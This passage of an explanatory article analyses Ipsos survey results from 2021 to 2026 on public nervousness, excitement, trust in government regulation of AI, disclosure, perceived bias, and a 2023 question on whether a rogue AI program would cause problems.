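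The set of countries surveyed kept changing. The 2024 edition covered 23,685 adults in 32 countries, including China again, and the 2025 edition covered 23,216 in 30 countries, without China. The same 24 countries appear in every edition from 2021 to 2025, so averages across them can show how much opinion changed. The 2025 figure for the last statement is from Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*.

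| Share who agreed | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous: published average | 39% | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| Nervous: same 24 countries | 39.0% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Excited: published average | Not asked | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Excited: same 24 countries | Not asked | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| More benefits than drawbacks: published average | 52% | 54% | 55% | 56% |
| More benefits than drawbacks: same 24 countries | 49.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
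| Will profoundly change daily life: published average | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |

In 2024 Carmichael asked whether nervousness had peaked or only reached a plateau before another rise. The published average had fallen by 2 points, but in the same 24 countries it fell by about 1 point, which is within the margin of error. China, where only 34% were nervous, had helped lower the published average. In 2025 nervousness in the 24 countries rose by 2 points, which is probably a small but real increase. By then slightly more people in those countries were nervous than excited.

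Yet the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks was higher in 2025 than in 2021 in 19 of the 24 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review that charts the Ipsos results, also noted increases in many countries. Most of the change was in high-income countries. The average rose from 41% to 47% in the 13 high-income countries and from 59% to 61% in the 11 emerging ones. Germany gained 12 points, and Australia, France and the Netherlands gained 10 each. The divide that Ipsos and the Forum had reported in 2022 therefore narrowed by about a quarter but remained wide.

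Ipsos published the fifth edition, covering 32 countries, in June 2026. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos wrote that "almost an even number" of people were excited and nervous, and that they were often the same people. The share expecting profound change in their daily life was 66%, almost unchanged since 2023. People in Asia and Latin America were still the most likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks.

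The new result was that the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of 28 countries, presumably those with results from the year before. This reversed the direction of 2025, when the share rose in 18 of 30 countries and fell in five. But it is weak evidence of a general decline. If the share were equally likely to rise or fall in each country, it would fall in at least 17 of the 28 about one time in six. The count also treats a fall of 1 point the same as a fall of 10.

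### Questions about safety and governance

The AI Monitor covers trust more than safety. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54% did and 37% did not, with trust highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%). Carmichael suggested that low trust might partly explain the high nervousness in the United States, and observed that people in many of the most excited countries also trusted their governments on AI.

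The national results support the second point better than the first. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government regulation and excitement is about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between trust and nervousness is close to zero. In Japan, only 32% trusted the government to regulate AI, but 29% were nervous, the lowest share in the survey. In Singapore, 58% were nervous even though trust was the highest. Part of the correlation between trust and excitement may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

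Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from wanting regulation. An American who doubts that Washington will regulate AI responsibly might want stricter rules or none at all. In 2025, 79% agreed that products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use", the survey statement closest to a demand for regulation. Agreement was at least 66% in every country. It was higher in Australia (85%) and the Netherlands (84%) than in Brazil (72%) or India (67%), although people in Brazil and India were more excited about AI.

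In 2023, 56% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group. Ipsos began asking the same question about people in 2024. In both 2024 and 2025, 54% trusted AI and 45% trusted people. Ipsos's 2024 summary was that the public saw humans as "more likely to discriminate than AI". Respondents judged AI and people separately and did not compare them directly, but more respondents trusted AI than trusted people in 29 of the 32 countries. These figures measure confidence in AI, which may be misplaced, not how biased AI systems are.

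The closest Ipsos came to asking about a loss of control over AI was in another Global Advisor survey, on people's predictions for 2023. Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. On average 27% thought so, virtually unchanged from the year before, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023). The share was much higher in India, Indonesia and China, which are among the countries most favourable to AI. People there may expect AI to be powerful in both good and bad ways, or they may be more willing to call any event likely.

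The question did not specify how serious the problems would be, so someone who expected a faulty trading program to disrupt a stock market could have answered "likely", as could someone who expected a catastrophe. It also covered only one year, so people who thought AI would become dangerous later had reason to answer "unlikely". The Forum's account does not mention Boyon, and work on Global Advisor is not enough evidence to credit Boyon with the question.

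The 2023 and 2024 AI surveys contain no question about loss of control or human extinction. The questions Ipsos added in 2025 were mostly about regulation, disclosure and particular uses, such as screening job applicants, writing news stories and creating political advertisements. Disinformation is the only broad social harm that Ipsos has measured more than once. In 2024, 37% of respondents expected AI to make it worse and 30% expected AI to reduce it. In 2025, the figures were 40% and 29%. The statement about nervousness does not measure concern about catastrophic risk specifically, because people can agree with it for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.
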